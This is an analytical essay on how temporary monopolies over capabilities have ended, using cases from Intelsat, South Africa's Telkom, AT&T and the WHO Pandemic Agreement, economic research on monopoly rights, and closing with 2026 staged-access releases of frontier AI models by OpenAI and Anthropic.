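WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on future pandemics, by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). The United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving WHO, took no part. Countries that join the agreement commit to work towards making medical products in more parts of the world, which Think Global Health's *Why Multilateralism Needs More Solidarity* describes as the first such obligation in any international agreement. These countries also agree to encourage technology transfer, but only on terms that both sides accept, so a company in Moderna's position could still decline.

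Manufacturers that join the agreement's sharing system would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and medicines as they produce them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. Poor countries would therefore receive doses from the beginning instead of waiting for a surplus. In return, the manufacturers would get quick access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

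The rules for this exchange belong in an annex that countries are still negotiating. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and extended the talks by up to a year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it for it to take effect.

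The main dispute is over when a manufacturer's obligation should begin. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign a binding contract when they receive a pathogen or its sequence, according to a report from the advocacy group Third World Network (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*). They have good reason for this, since a company that already has the sequence needs little more from the country that supplied it. In September, negotiators were also still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador said negotiators had made considerable progress on access and benefit sharing (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte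 bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*).

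## Monopolies created with an end date

Some monopolies are created by a law, treaty or contract that also sets when they end, or when the parties must meet to renegotiate. Patents work this way, so when Bell's expired in the 1890s, rivals could enter the telephone business without anyone's consent. President Trump's order on Covid vaccines, by contrast, set no date for sharing them.

An end date helps only if it is still enforced when it arrives. By then the holder has gained customers, equipment and experience, and the government that granted the monopoly may have come to depend on it. The default also matters, because the holder has to persuade someone to extend a monopoly that lapses automatically, but only has to wait if the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones. The satellite consortium Intelsat, founded in 1964, kept its old terms until its members replaced them, while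 the telephone monopolies that many governments sold in the 1990s expired on a fixed day.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the summer of 1960 AT&T told regulators that it planned a global satellite network. It had done some of the most important early research. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a body like Intelsat for artificial general intelligence, letting AT&T go ahead was probably the fastest way to get an international service, though not a global one.

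AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations. A geostationary satellite stays above one spot on the earth, so a few can cover most of the world and the stations can be simpler. But geostationary technology was less developed, and since most overseas calls ran between the United States and Europe, AT&T had little commercial reason to wait for a system that could also serve Africa or Asia.

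The government did have a reason. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The answer he accepted included a moon landing and a global satellite system. The satellites would carry American broadcasts and build goodwill in countries that might otherwise turn to the Soviet Union. The armed forces wanted geostationary satellites because their ground stations could be portable. The State Department did not want a telephone company negotiating with foreign governments on such a sensitive subject, and people generally disliked the idea of giving AT&T another monopoly.

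Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which led to a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). The company dated its founding to 1 February 1963 and described its task as building a global system together with other countries (COMSAT, 1978). Communications carriers held half its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

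The United States could have built the satellites alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in 1964 and had ordered its first satellite before any other country signed. But the United States needed other countries' cooperation, because each had to build a ground station or let Americans build one, and each had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a group for the best terms they could get.

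### A majority for now and a promise to renegotiate

The founding members signed the treaty on 20 August 1964. The treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made COMSAT the manager of the satellites under a committee of the owners. Each owner's votes were proportional to its share of the costs, which was based on estimates of international telephone traffic. American negotiators had also counted domestic calls of over 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the US share further.

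Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent and says it could never fall below 50.5 percent, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. The treaty let later members take up to 17 percent in total, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, which could have reduced a 60.1 percent share to 49.9 percent. If the minimum was 50.5 percent, the United States must have started with nearly 61 percent.

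With 61 percent of the votes, the United States could pass ordinary decisions by itself. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the charges to users, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5 percent. The other members together had only 39 percent, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed the support of at least one European member.

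On certain matters, however, such as a launch, a contract or part of the budget for the first satellites, the Europeans could block a decision for only 60 days. After that, the extra votes required fell to 8.5, and the United States could overrule Europe with the help of the other three. This became harder as new members joined. If they had taken up the full 17 percent, the three would have had about 7.1 votes between them, and the United States would have needed another supporter. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, though members presumably knew how a vote would have gone.

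As members, allies also had free access to the consortium's inventions and technical data. The committee tried to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. This condition favoured American companies as long as they were ahead.

In return for this early control, the United States agreed to renegotiate. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report reflecting "all shades of opinion". The American government then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970.

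As written, this was a weak promise. Keeping the interim arrangements permanently was one of the options the report had to cover, and the treaty stayed in force until a replacement took effect. The United States benefited from the interim terms, so it could gain by delaying, and its negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans were willing to accept poor terms in 1964 in exchange for the chance to renegotiate when they were stronger.

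### What changed in 1973

The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, meeting both fixed deadlines, but the delegates missed the target date for a result. They spent most of 1969 reducing the number of competing proposals and had no basis for a draft until Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970. They agreed on a text in May 1971. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it came into force on 12 February 1973. By then the interim terms, which should have lasted less than five and a half years, had lasted eight and a half.

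The new agreement capped the United States at 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the satellites, so it could no longer win a vote alone. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff in a transition that lasted until 1979. The members kept the aim of a single global system but added a procedure for countries to set up separate ones. In 1974 an American rocket launched Symphonie, a regional satellite built by France and Germany.

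The United States gave up a good deal, and nobody could have forced it to. The new agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the interim members, who together held at least two-thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half the shares, so the agreement could not have taken effect without its approval. It was also the only Western power that could launch satellites of this kind until Europe's Ariane rocket arrived in 1979.

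Forethought's explanation is that the Americans cared most about the early decisions. They had wanted geostationary satellites and wide coverage, and by 1969 they had both. After that, extra votes were worth less to them than the goodwill of the countries they had built the system to impress. This is plausible, and the foreign ground stations lend it some support, because Intelsat earned its money from calls that other countries chose to send. If it is right, the treaty worked under favourable conditions. If the American lead had been growing in 1969, or the main choices had still been open, the same clause would have given the allies little more than a right to attend meetings.

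The system's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. Under the treaty, the members hoped to achieve basic global coverage by late 1967. They reached it in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That was late by the treaty's schedule but early by most other standards, five years after the treaty and eight after Kennedy announced the plan. Coverage meant that a country on any inhabited continent could use the service if it had a ground station, even if few of its people had telephones.

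Renegotiation spread control of the monopoly without ending it. Intelsat kept nearly all international satellite traffic for over a decade, and what eventually reduced its position had little to do with the clause of 1964. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972 and the United States in 1974. A European regional system began operating in 1982, President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. (The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small.)

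Competition then weakened the bargain between rich and poor members. Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition from cables forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Forethought thinks rich members stopped supporting the organisation largely because of this and because the end of the Cold War removed the United States' reason to please developing countries. In 2001, 37 years after Intelsat's founding, the members turned it into a private company, though the treaty had set no date for doing so.

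### Selling a monopoly for a fixed number of years

Many developing countries privatised their state telephone companies in the 1990s. The government often promised the buyer an *exclusivity period*, a fixed number of years in which no competitor could offer the same service. In exchange, the licence might require the company to build a set number of lines, including some in places where they would lose money.

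The official argument was that a telephone company protected from competition could use profits from businesses and long-distance callers to pay for lines to poor households, and would have time to modernise before rivals arrived. Unlike Insull's exclusive territories, these monopolies would last perhaps five or ten years.

Governments also had a simpler motive. *Telecommunications Privatization in Developing Countries* (Wallsten 2000) points out that they usually granted exclusivity to get a higher price for the company. Suppose the company would earn $100 million a year with competitors and $160 million without them, and buyers want a 15 percent return. Five years of exclusivity then add about $201 million to what the company is worth to a buyer, and ten years add about $301 million. Buyers discount distant profits heavily, so on these assumptions each extra year adds less than the one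 before, and the second five years add only half as much as the first. But a household that the monopoly leaves without a telephone is no better off in year eight than in year two.

In *Privatizing Monopolies in Developing Countries* (2004), the economist Scott Wallsten tested whether exclusivity had these drawbacks. He used a new database of privatisation details, sponsored by Stanford University and the World Bank, to compare companies sold with and without exclusivity and to follow companies and countries over time. He found that exclusivity was associated with significantly higher sale prices, but also with significantly less investment by the company in its network, fewer payphones, fewer mobile phones and less international calling.

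The investment result is the most damaging to the official argument, since the monopoly was supposed to pay for new lines. But these are correlations, and governments did not grant exclusivity at random. A country with unstable politics or a bad credit record may have had to offer a monopoly to attract any buyer, and the same problems would have discouraged investment afterwards. Tracking countries over time reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a government may choose exclusivity just when its prospects are getting worse. The higher sale price is harder to explain this way, since buyers should pay less for a telephone company in a risky country. Given Wallsten's findings, anyone who claims that a protected company will build faster should at least have to provide evidence for it.

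### Telkom's five years

South Africa attached unusually demanding conditions to its telephone monopoly. Apartheid had left most black households without a telephone, and the government elected in 1994 made wider service a priority. In May 1997 it sold 30 percent of the state company, Telkom, to Thintana, a consortium of the American company SBC and Telekom Malaysia. The stake cost about R5.6 billion at the price Telkom later reported. Thintana received effective control of Telkom's operations until May 2002, and Telkom had the exclusive right to provide ordinary fixed-line service until 7 May 2002.

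Telkom expanded its network quickly at first. In a briefing recorded in the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Telkom* (1999), it told members of parliament that it had installed more than 900,000 lines in its first two years, over 120,000 more than its licence required. The new lines included 59,600 payphones, and 1,381 villages had received telephones for the first time. In the second year, the company had met 14 of its 16 targets for lines and service quality.

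One member asked how many lines Telkom had cut off since receiving the licence. Sizwe Nxasana, the chief executive, had no figure but said "the number is not that high". He also said Telkom was judged on active telephones and counted only those.

Telkom (2003) disclosed in its annual report that it had disconnected "a substantial number" of lines, mostly in the two years to March 2002, because customers had not paid. The problem was worst in the poor areas where its licence had obliged it to build. Unpaid bills cost the company R671 million in the first of those years and R965 million in the second.

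The same report gives the number of lines in service per employee, which can be used to estimate the total number of lines. It also gives the number of mobile customers per 100 South Africans.

| End of March | Telkom lines in service | Mobile customers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 5.1 million | 8.0 |
| 2000 | 5.5 million | 12.1 |
| 2001 | 4.9 million | 19.1 |
| 2002 | 4.9 million | 24.2 |
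| 2003 | 4.8 million | 30.2 |

Telkom thus ended its exclusivity period with fewer working lines than it had three years earlier, although it had kept building new ones. It invested R41.7 billion in its fixed-line business over the five years to March 2002, including R27.9 billion on new lines and modernisation. By 2003 almost every line ran through a digital exchange, and Telkom had 137 lines per employee, up from 82 in 1998, but these improvements did most for people who could already afford a telephone.

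The licence had set targets for building lines, but poor households lacked the income to keep one. Preparing for competition may have made this worse, because Telkom moved its prices closer to the cost of each service, which usually means charging more for the local line.

Mobile phones spread much faster, and Telkom's exclusive right did not cover them. Two companies, Vodacom and MTN, had held mobile licences since 1993, and a third, Cell C, joined them in November 2001. Based on Vodacom's estimates of its market share, South Africa had about 3.3 million mobile customers in March 1999 and 13.8 million in March 2003, nearly three times the number of Telkom lines. This comparison overstates mobile's lead a little, because a family can share a fixed line and about 18 percent of Vodacom's customers were inactive.

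Prepayment probably mattered as much as competition. By March 2003, 85 percent of Vodacom's South African customers paid in advance. If they ran out of money, they stopped making calls for a while but built up no debt and did not lose their connection at once, whereas Telkom billed and then disconnected customers in the same position. Shared telephones helped too. Vodacom's 29,000 community telephones each carried over 3,000 minutes of calls a month, compared with 54 for a typical prepaid customer.

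For most of the period there were only two mobile companies, Telkom owned half of the larger one, and radio reaches scattered customers more cheaply than copper wire, so this was not a case of open competition beating a monopoly. South Africa's record also differs from Wallsten's average, in which exclusivity was associated with fewer mobile phones, most likely because South Africa had licensed its mobile companies before it sold the fixed-line monopoly, so the buyer could not obtain protection from them. Excluding mobile service from the monopoly helped most South Africans more than the monopoly's time limit did.

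### When the date arrived

Telkom's exclusive right expired on schedule on 7 May 2002, but no competitor was ready. On 31 May, the regulator, ICASA, announced in its *Notice of Intention to Issue a Public Switched Telecommunications Service (PSTS) Licence* (2002) that it would license a second national operator. ICASA received only two bids and rejected both. The communications minister started a new process, which attracted four bidders, and in mid-2003 she still expected to grant the licence later that year. The government had also identified 27 poorly served areas for small local operators and invited applications for ten of them, but nobody had applied.

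Telkom had warned parliament about this in September 1999, when it said the time was approaching to write the rules for competition. It had its own interests in mind, since it wanted new companies to carry an equal share of the social obligations, but it was right about the timetable. A licence awarded in 2000 or 2001, to take effect on 8 May 2002, would have given a rival time to raise money and plan a network before the monopoly ended.

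The building targets stopped binding Telkom when its exclusivity ended. In the year to March 2003 it spent about R4 billion on its fixed-line business, half its annual average for the previous five years, and told investors that it could compete without building many more lines.

South Africa's end date was formally stronger than Intelsat's because it needed no one's consent, but the government, which was responsible for acting on it, had mixed motives. It chose Telkom's rival and wrote the rules, but it also owned most of Telkom and had received R615 million in dividends in the first two years. In March 2003, ten months after the exclusivity expired, it sold another 28 percent of the company to the public for R4.3 billion, and Wallsten's results suggest that investors would have paid less if Telkom had faced a national competitor. Officials did not necessarily delay on purpose. But even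 the legislators who were supposed to prepare for competition were in no hurry for it, since the chair of the parliamentary committee said at the 1999 briefing that Telkom had to be "viable and protected".

Intelsat's members had no court to go to, but they were better placed to insist that the promise be kept. The countries that stood to gain votes in 1973 had signed the original treaty, sat on its committee and controlled the ground stations and much of the traffic. The United States also had a reason to keep its word, because it wanted them to remain willing customers and allies. In South Africa, households without a line and investors who had not yet entered the market had the most to gain from a second telephone company. Neither group was a party to the contract between the government and Thintana, and the contract gave them no way to demand that a competitor be in place by May 2002.

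## What made holders give up control

A promise to share a capability later faces what economists call a *commitment problem*. The holder makes the promise when it needs support, but has to keep it years later, when it may no longer need that support and has come to rely on the income from the capability. Even a holder that made the promise sincerely may then prefer to keep control.

For a holder that cares only about money, a simple rule describes when it will release the capability:

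L + pD ≥ K

Suppose a holder will earn 100 if it keeps control (K) and 40 after release (L), and the penalty for refusing is 300 if somebody enforces the promise (D). Release costs the holder 60, so it gives up control only if the expected penalty is at least 60. The chance of enforcement (p) must therefore be at least 60/300, or 20 percent.

A holder that expects a 30 percent chance of enforcement would plan to release control, and could honestly promise to. But over the following years it may win customers, gain allies in government and become the only body that can run an essential service. If this cuts the chance of enforcement to 10 percent, refusing becomes the better choice, because 40 + 30 is less than 100. The holder's income from control has probably also grown. If K rises to 160, the holder will release control only if the chance of enforcement is at least 40 percent.

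Lobbying by the Defense Department saved the Bell System from a breakup in the 1950s, according to Watzinger and colleagues. But the government broke Bell up in 1984 despite its size. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) notes that before the breakup it had more than a million employees and provided over 85 percent of local telephone service. By then it also had rivals such as MCI, which had good reason to keep complaining.

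Some holders gave up control without being threatened. The War Production Board did not sell penicillin, so it had no income to lose, and the National Science Foundation saved money by closing its network. In 1973, the goodwill of Intelsat's other members probably made giving up control about as valuable to the United States as keeping it.

If everyone else would gain more from release than the holder would lose, they could in principle pay the holder to release the capability. In the example with a 10 percent chance of enforcement, a payment of 30 would be enough. But this bargain has a commitment problem too. If the public pays first, the holder can keep both the money and the capability, and if the holder releases first, the public no longer has a reason to pay. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested such bargains in a laboratory and found that people reached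 better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. Governments and large companies may behave differently from people in a laboratory, but they face the same commitment problem.

### How protected groups block better methods

Economists have also studied how much a society loses when a protected group can block better methods. In *Monopoly Rights* (1997; final version 1999), Prescott and Parente modelled an economy in which one group in each industry, such as a union, is the only seller of its services to firms using a particular production process. They found that ending this arrangement could roughly triple output without more labour or capital. Earlier studies had estimated that monopoly reduced output by a few percent at most.

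In such models, the group resists better methods because buyers want only a little more of its product when the price falls. Suppose it sells 100 units at a price of 4 and earns 400. If a new machine doubles output and the price has to fall to 1 to sell all 200 units, the group earns only 200.

*Monopoly Rights Can Reduce Income Big Time* (Herrendorf and Teixeira, 2003) extended the model to include machinery and buildings. In the extended model, monopoly makes equipment more expensive, so the rest of the economy uses less of it. The estimated income gap between a competitive economy and one with monopoly rights grew from a factor of 2.7 to 10.8. For comparison, average income in the richest tenth of countries was about thirty times that in the poorest tenth.

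These figures are calculated from models, and the larger one depends on the strong assumption that equipment is relatively expensive in poor countries because monopoly rights are stronger there. If poor transport or unstable government explains part of the price difference, 10.8 is too high.

Herrendorf and Teixeira also cite Susan Wolcott's comparison of Japanese and Indian textile mills. Between 1920 and 1938, output per worker tripled in Japan and stagnated in India. The Bombay region had about 1,000 strikes between the wars, mostly against changes that would have let mills employ fewer people. Japan's mills had no unions, but they also employed mainly young women who stayed only a few years and had less reason to defend their jobs.

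Industries that lost their protection provide more direct evidence. Schmitz (2012), in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, reports that foreign producers in the 1980s offered iron ore and cement in American markets at half the local price. Unions had enforced such strict rules about who could do which task that a machine operator could not hold a tool for a repairman. When the industries relaxed these rules, output per worker doubled within a few years.

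Schmitz estimates that the rules had wasted about 20 percent of the value these industries added. If other industries with similar rules, which made up about a quarter of the American economy, lost as much, the national loss was 5 percent. He calls this estimate extremely crude. It is far below the threefold gain in Prescott and Parente's model, though monopoly rights presumably do less damage in the United States than in a poor country.

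These groups were protecting their jobs and incomes, and had not promised to share anything. The research therefore shows how much harm a refusal to give up control can do, but provides little evidence about how often holders break their promises.

### When rulers fear losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that a group strong enough to block a technology may do so, rather than allow it and tax the proceeds, because the group could lose its political power if the technology is adopted. Without that power, it could not collect the tax or count on anyone to compensate it.

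In their model, a monopolist also runs the government. It blocks a rival's better technology when

(q − s)R + M − sX > C

Suppose a ruling group earns 100 from being in power and 20 from an old technology. It can spend 5 to block a rival's new technology, or let the rival in and collect 30 in tax. If its power is secure either way, blocking protects the profit of 20 but gives up the 30 in tax, a loss of 10 even before the cost of blocking, so the group lets the rival in. If admitting the rival would cut the group's chance of staying in power from 90 to 50 percent, blocking protects 40 in expected income from power and the profit of 20, and gives up only 15 in expected tax. That gain of 45 exceeds the cost of 5, so the group blocks the technology.

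Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, but the Habsburg empire had only 1,357 km and Russia 501 km. Landowners dominated politics in all four countries. In Britain they could rely on the House of Lords, and in Germany they later allied themselves with industrialists. The Russian and Austrian elites feared that industry would bring revolution. Russia changed its policy only after defeat in the Crimean War showed how dangerous it was to be backward.

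This reading is plausible, but Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation for the difference speculative. Russia was also much poorer than Britain and would probably have built fewer railways under any government.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, a later paper by Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), argues that elites rarely block change when they face strong political competition or are so entrenched that change does not threaten them. They are most likely to block it when they have little competition but could still lose power. A stronger holder may therefore be more willing to let go than a weaker one. AT&T fits this pattern. In 1956 it gave up its patents fairly easily because it kept its telephone monopoly, which mattered more to it.

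### Whether lobbying slows adoption

Lobbying is hard to measure because much of it happens in private, so Comin and Hobijn looked for its effects in their working paper *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2005, revised 2006). They reasoned that producers of an old technology will lobby against a new one only if the old one can still compete. The old way of making steel, which took two weeks to produce 50 pounds, could not compete with the Bessemer process, which made five tons in half an hour. But early telephones were only a moderate improvement on the telegraph for many purposes, so telegraph companies still had a market worth defending.

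Suppose democracies adopt technologies like Bessemer steel two years sooner than dictatorships, and technologies like the telephone twelve years sooner. Better schools or higher incomes could explain two years of the lead in both groups. Comin and Hobijn would attribute the telephone group's other ten years to lobbying, because they assume dictatorships are easier to lobby.

In a study of 20 technologies in 23 leading industrial countries over 215 years, democracy and effective courts sped up the spread of technologies more when those technologies had a close competitor. Military rule slowed the spread more in those cases, and so did legislatures with more freedom to pass rules, which suggests that a strong legislature doesn't always help.

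Comin and Hobijn attribute 50 percent of the variation in adoption to lobbying by comparing 0.46 with 0.9. But they call the 0.9 a variance and the 0.46 a "dispersion". If 0.46 is a standard deviation, lobbying's share is 0.46²/0.9, or 24 percent.

Some of the results are also fragile. The effect of the courts disappeared in several checks. When Comin and Hobijn used only changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and became statistically weak, and only the effect of legislatures held up well. Their results are reasonable evidence that lobbying delays some technologies, but the size of the delay is uncertain.

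In China, boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic opposed railways, and the obstacles ranged from refused permits to blown-up bridges. At the end of the nineteenth century, China had only 829 km of track, while Spain, a far smaller country, had 13 times as much. In Japan, domestic manufacturers persuaded the military government of the 1930s to restrict foreign investment in telephone equipment. Japan then fell behind France in telephones per person and did not catch up until 1960, though the Second World War must explain part of that delay.

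### What monopoly profits pay for

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that monopoly profits pay for inventions that would not otherwise exist. Slow Boring's *The Nobel Prize-winning case for a little bit of monopoly* quotes his claim that the trail of progress leads "precisely to the door of the large concerns". If he was right, forcing every holder to share immediately would mean fewer inventions to share.

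One argument for a temporary monopoly is that inventors keep little of the value they create. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that they capture about 2.2 percent of the benefit to society. Suppose a new capability would be worth 1,000 to society and cost 50 to develop. A company that expected to keep only 22 would not develop it, but it might if a few years of monopoly raised its share to 60, which would still leave most of the benefit to the public.

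*Competition and Innovation*, by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. This supports allowing some market power, but not necessarily a single holder, since a company with no rivals may have little reason to replace a product that already sells.

Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but company documents show that AT&T managers withheld it because they feared people would make fewer calls. According to Schnitzer and Watzinger, Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed much of the technology.

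Schnitzer and Watzinger used the 1984 breakup for a broader test, comparing American patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields that the breakup did not affect. Both had followed similar trends until 1982, when the government announced the settlement. Patenting in Bell's fields then grew by 19 percent more than in the other fields, or about 1,000 extra patents a year, and the patents covered a wider variety of approaches. Bell's own patents fell by about 100 a year, but the number of its most frequently cited patents did not fall.

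Some of the increase may reflect advances in electronics that happened to suit telephones. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that the country needed AT&T's monopoly in the 1980s to keep inventing. They are much weaker evidence about 1925, when AT&T founded Bell Labs and few other companies could have paid for it. Schumpeter's argument is therefore stronger for a monopoly that lasts long enough to recover the cost of an invention than for one with no end date. Governments can also pay for development themselves and make sharing a condition of the money. Operation Warp Speed paid for development of Moderna's vaccine but did not set that condition.

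### The cases compared

The years in the table below run from the start of the holder's control, or of the plan to concentrate, until release. Where the holder released nothing, they run until most of the intended users had the service. The count starts with the federal loans of 1935 for farms and with the lawsuit of 1949 for Bell's other patents.

| Case | Reason given for concentration | What spread | Years taken | What forced or induced release |
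|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in cities | Lower costs | Use | 43 (1892–1935) | No release; costs fell, and gas and private generators competed |
| Electricity on farms | Lower costs, but farms left out | Use, control, some know-how | About 15 (1935–1950) | No release; public loans paid for cooperatives |
| Bell's first telephones | Reward for invention | Use, know-how | 17 (1876–1893) | Patents expired |
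| AT&T's national system | One connected network | Mostly use before release, know-how after | 77 (1907–1984) | Rivals, regulators and an antitrust suit |
| Transistor | Secure income for research | Know-how | 5 (1947–1952) | Antitrust suit; hope of learning from licensees |
| Bell's other patents | Secure income for research | Know-how, outside telephones | 7 (1949–1956) | Court order agreed with the government |
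| Shared computers | Large machines cheaper to use | Use, control, some know-how | 39 (1961–2000) | No release; chips became cheap |
| NSF network | Shared access to costly machines | Use | 10 (1985–1995) | Agency had no profit to lose; private suppliers existed |
| Penicillin in the US | Scarcity | Use, know-how among companies | Under 2 (1943–1945) | Twenty manufacturers ended the shortage |
| Polio vaccine in the US | Scarcity, safety | Use | About 2 (1955–1957) | Several manufacturers ended the shortage |
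| Covid-19 vaccines | Scarcity, early investment | Use, know-how in India | About 2 (2020–2022) | Surplus doses; a licence with teaching |
| Intelsat | One global system | Control | 9 (1964–1973) | Duty to renegotiate; American wish for goodwill |
| Telkom in South Africa | Profits to pay for new lines | Use, mainly through mobile companies | 5 (1997–2002) | Fixed expiry date, but no rival was ready |

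A Harvard blog post, *Technology Diffusion Study by Diego A. Comin and Bart Hobijn* (2008), reports that the average country takes 47 years to adopt a typical technology. The periods in the table look short by comparison, but most of the rows cover one rich country rather than many, and several count only the time until a legal change.

Across the rows, holders seem to have given up control sooner when doing so did not threaten their income. The War Production Board and the National Science Foundation, which earned nothing from control, gave it up within ten years. AT&T earned a great deal from its national network and kept control of it for 77 years. The company shared the transistor after only five years, but that did not endanger its main business.

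### Six conditions for release

**An outside rival** makes refusing to give up control less profitable, because customers can leave. Foreign competition had this effect on American cement and iron ore, and the Crimean War had a similar effect on Russia's rulers. The economist Stephen Parente, quoted in *The Wealth of Nations Depends on How Open They Are*, called trade "great for getting rid of these vested interests". Rivals are less useful when the holder can buy them. In the early American telephone industry, Bell bought many of the independent companies with Congress's approval.

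**An enforceable legal duty** to give up control raises the expected penalty for keeping it. It is the only one of the six conditions that can directly compel a profitable holder to give up control, and the breakup of AT&T is the clearest example. But the duty has to cover whatever keeps competitors out. The 1956 order to license Bell's patents did almost nothing for telephone manufacturers because they still had hardly anyone to sell to.

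**A fixed trigger** settles in advance when a holder must give up control, so the holder cannot keep saying it is too early. The expiry of Bell's patents in the 1890s worked well because thousands of companies could enter the business. Telkom's monopoly also expired on time, but the government had not licensed a competitor. A legislature can postpone the date. The American sugar cartel of 1934 depended on laws that Congress had to renew, and according to Schmitz the industry got them renewed for 40 years. The cartel lost its political support only when world sugar prices soared in 1974.

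**Public money for those left out** can pay someone else to serve the people whom the holder finds unprofitable, even if the holder doesn't change its decision. The farm cooperatives provided service this way. This is the best remedy where a service is available but too expensive to extend. It works badly when there is nothing to buy, as with COVAX in early 2021.

**Know-how that others can copy** lets new producers start once a holder gives up control, and gives outsiders a way around a holder that refuses. Bell's lessons on the transistor and the penicillin companies' shared methods both led quickly to new producers. Moderna's promise not to enforce its patents did not, because it didn't share its manufacturing methods. Producers with permission and know-how still need customers, and Aspen in South Africa received no orders for its Covid vaccine.

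**Falling costs** can let a technology spread without the holder's consent. Personal computers spread mainly for this reason, and Comin and Hobijn's research suggests that lobbying against a technology is futile when it is far better than the old one. But falling costs help only if they are the costs that keep people out. Cheaper power generation didn't bring electricity to most American farms, because their main expense was the wire, and cheaper chips did little for companies whose programs ran only on IBM mainframes.

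The six conditions explain the spread of use and know-how better than the spread of control. Intelsat's smaller members gained votes in 1973, but they had been able to vote from the beginning. Farmers controlled their cooperatives because they owned them from the start, and people controlled their personal computers because they had bought them. After the 1984 breakup, AT&T's customers could choose another long-distance company, but they gained no vote in running any telephone company.

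## Staged access to frontier AI models in 2026

AI companies now argue for temporary concentration one model at a time. Under *staged access*, a developer releases a new model to selected users before the public, usually for security reasons. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to criminals as well as to the people who maintain the software, and the maintainers need time to fix them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and released a version to the public within weeks. The US government increasingly helped decide who could use such models before their public release.

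### What OpenAI promised to share

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. Sutskever had proposed a similar approach two years earlier, with the benefits shared widely but less of the know-how.

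In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that the company would resist the concentration of power and give everyone access to AI, and that key decisions should be "not just made by AI labs" (Altman, 2026). He did not name a procedure for including outsiders in those decisions. He also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to give up some user "empowerment" for more "resilience", an exception broad enough to cover almost any restriction.

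Altman admitted that OpenAI had not needed to restrict GPT-2, an early language model. He now calls the company's worry about releasing the model's trained parameters "misplaced", but credits that worry with leading OpenAI to release models gradually, so that society can adapt to each one. A false alarm about a weak model is little evidence that later alarms are false, but it shows that a developer can misjudge the danger of its own product.

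In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compared AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and set the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They acknowledged that electricity's benefits had arrived unevenly, but did not say who would help spread AI as federal loans had helped bring electricity to American farms. They wrote that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, but gave no date for the personal AGI.

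### Mythos Preview and its selected users

On 7 April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

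Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It aimed eventually to let its users deploy models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It set no date for this and would judge for itself when the safeguards met that condition.

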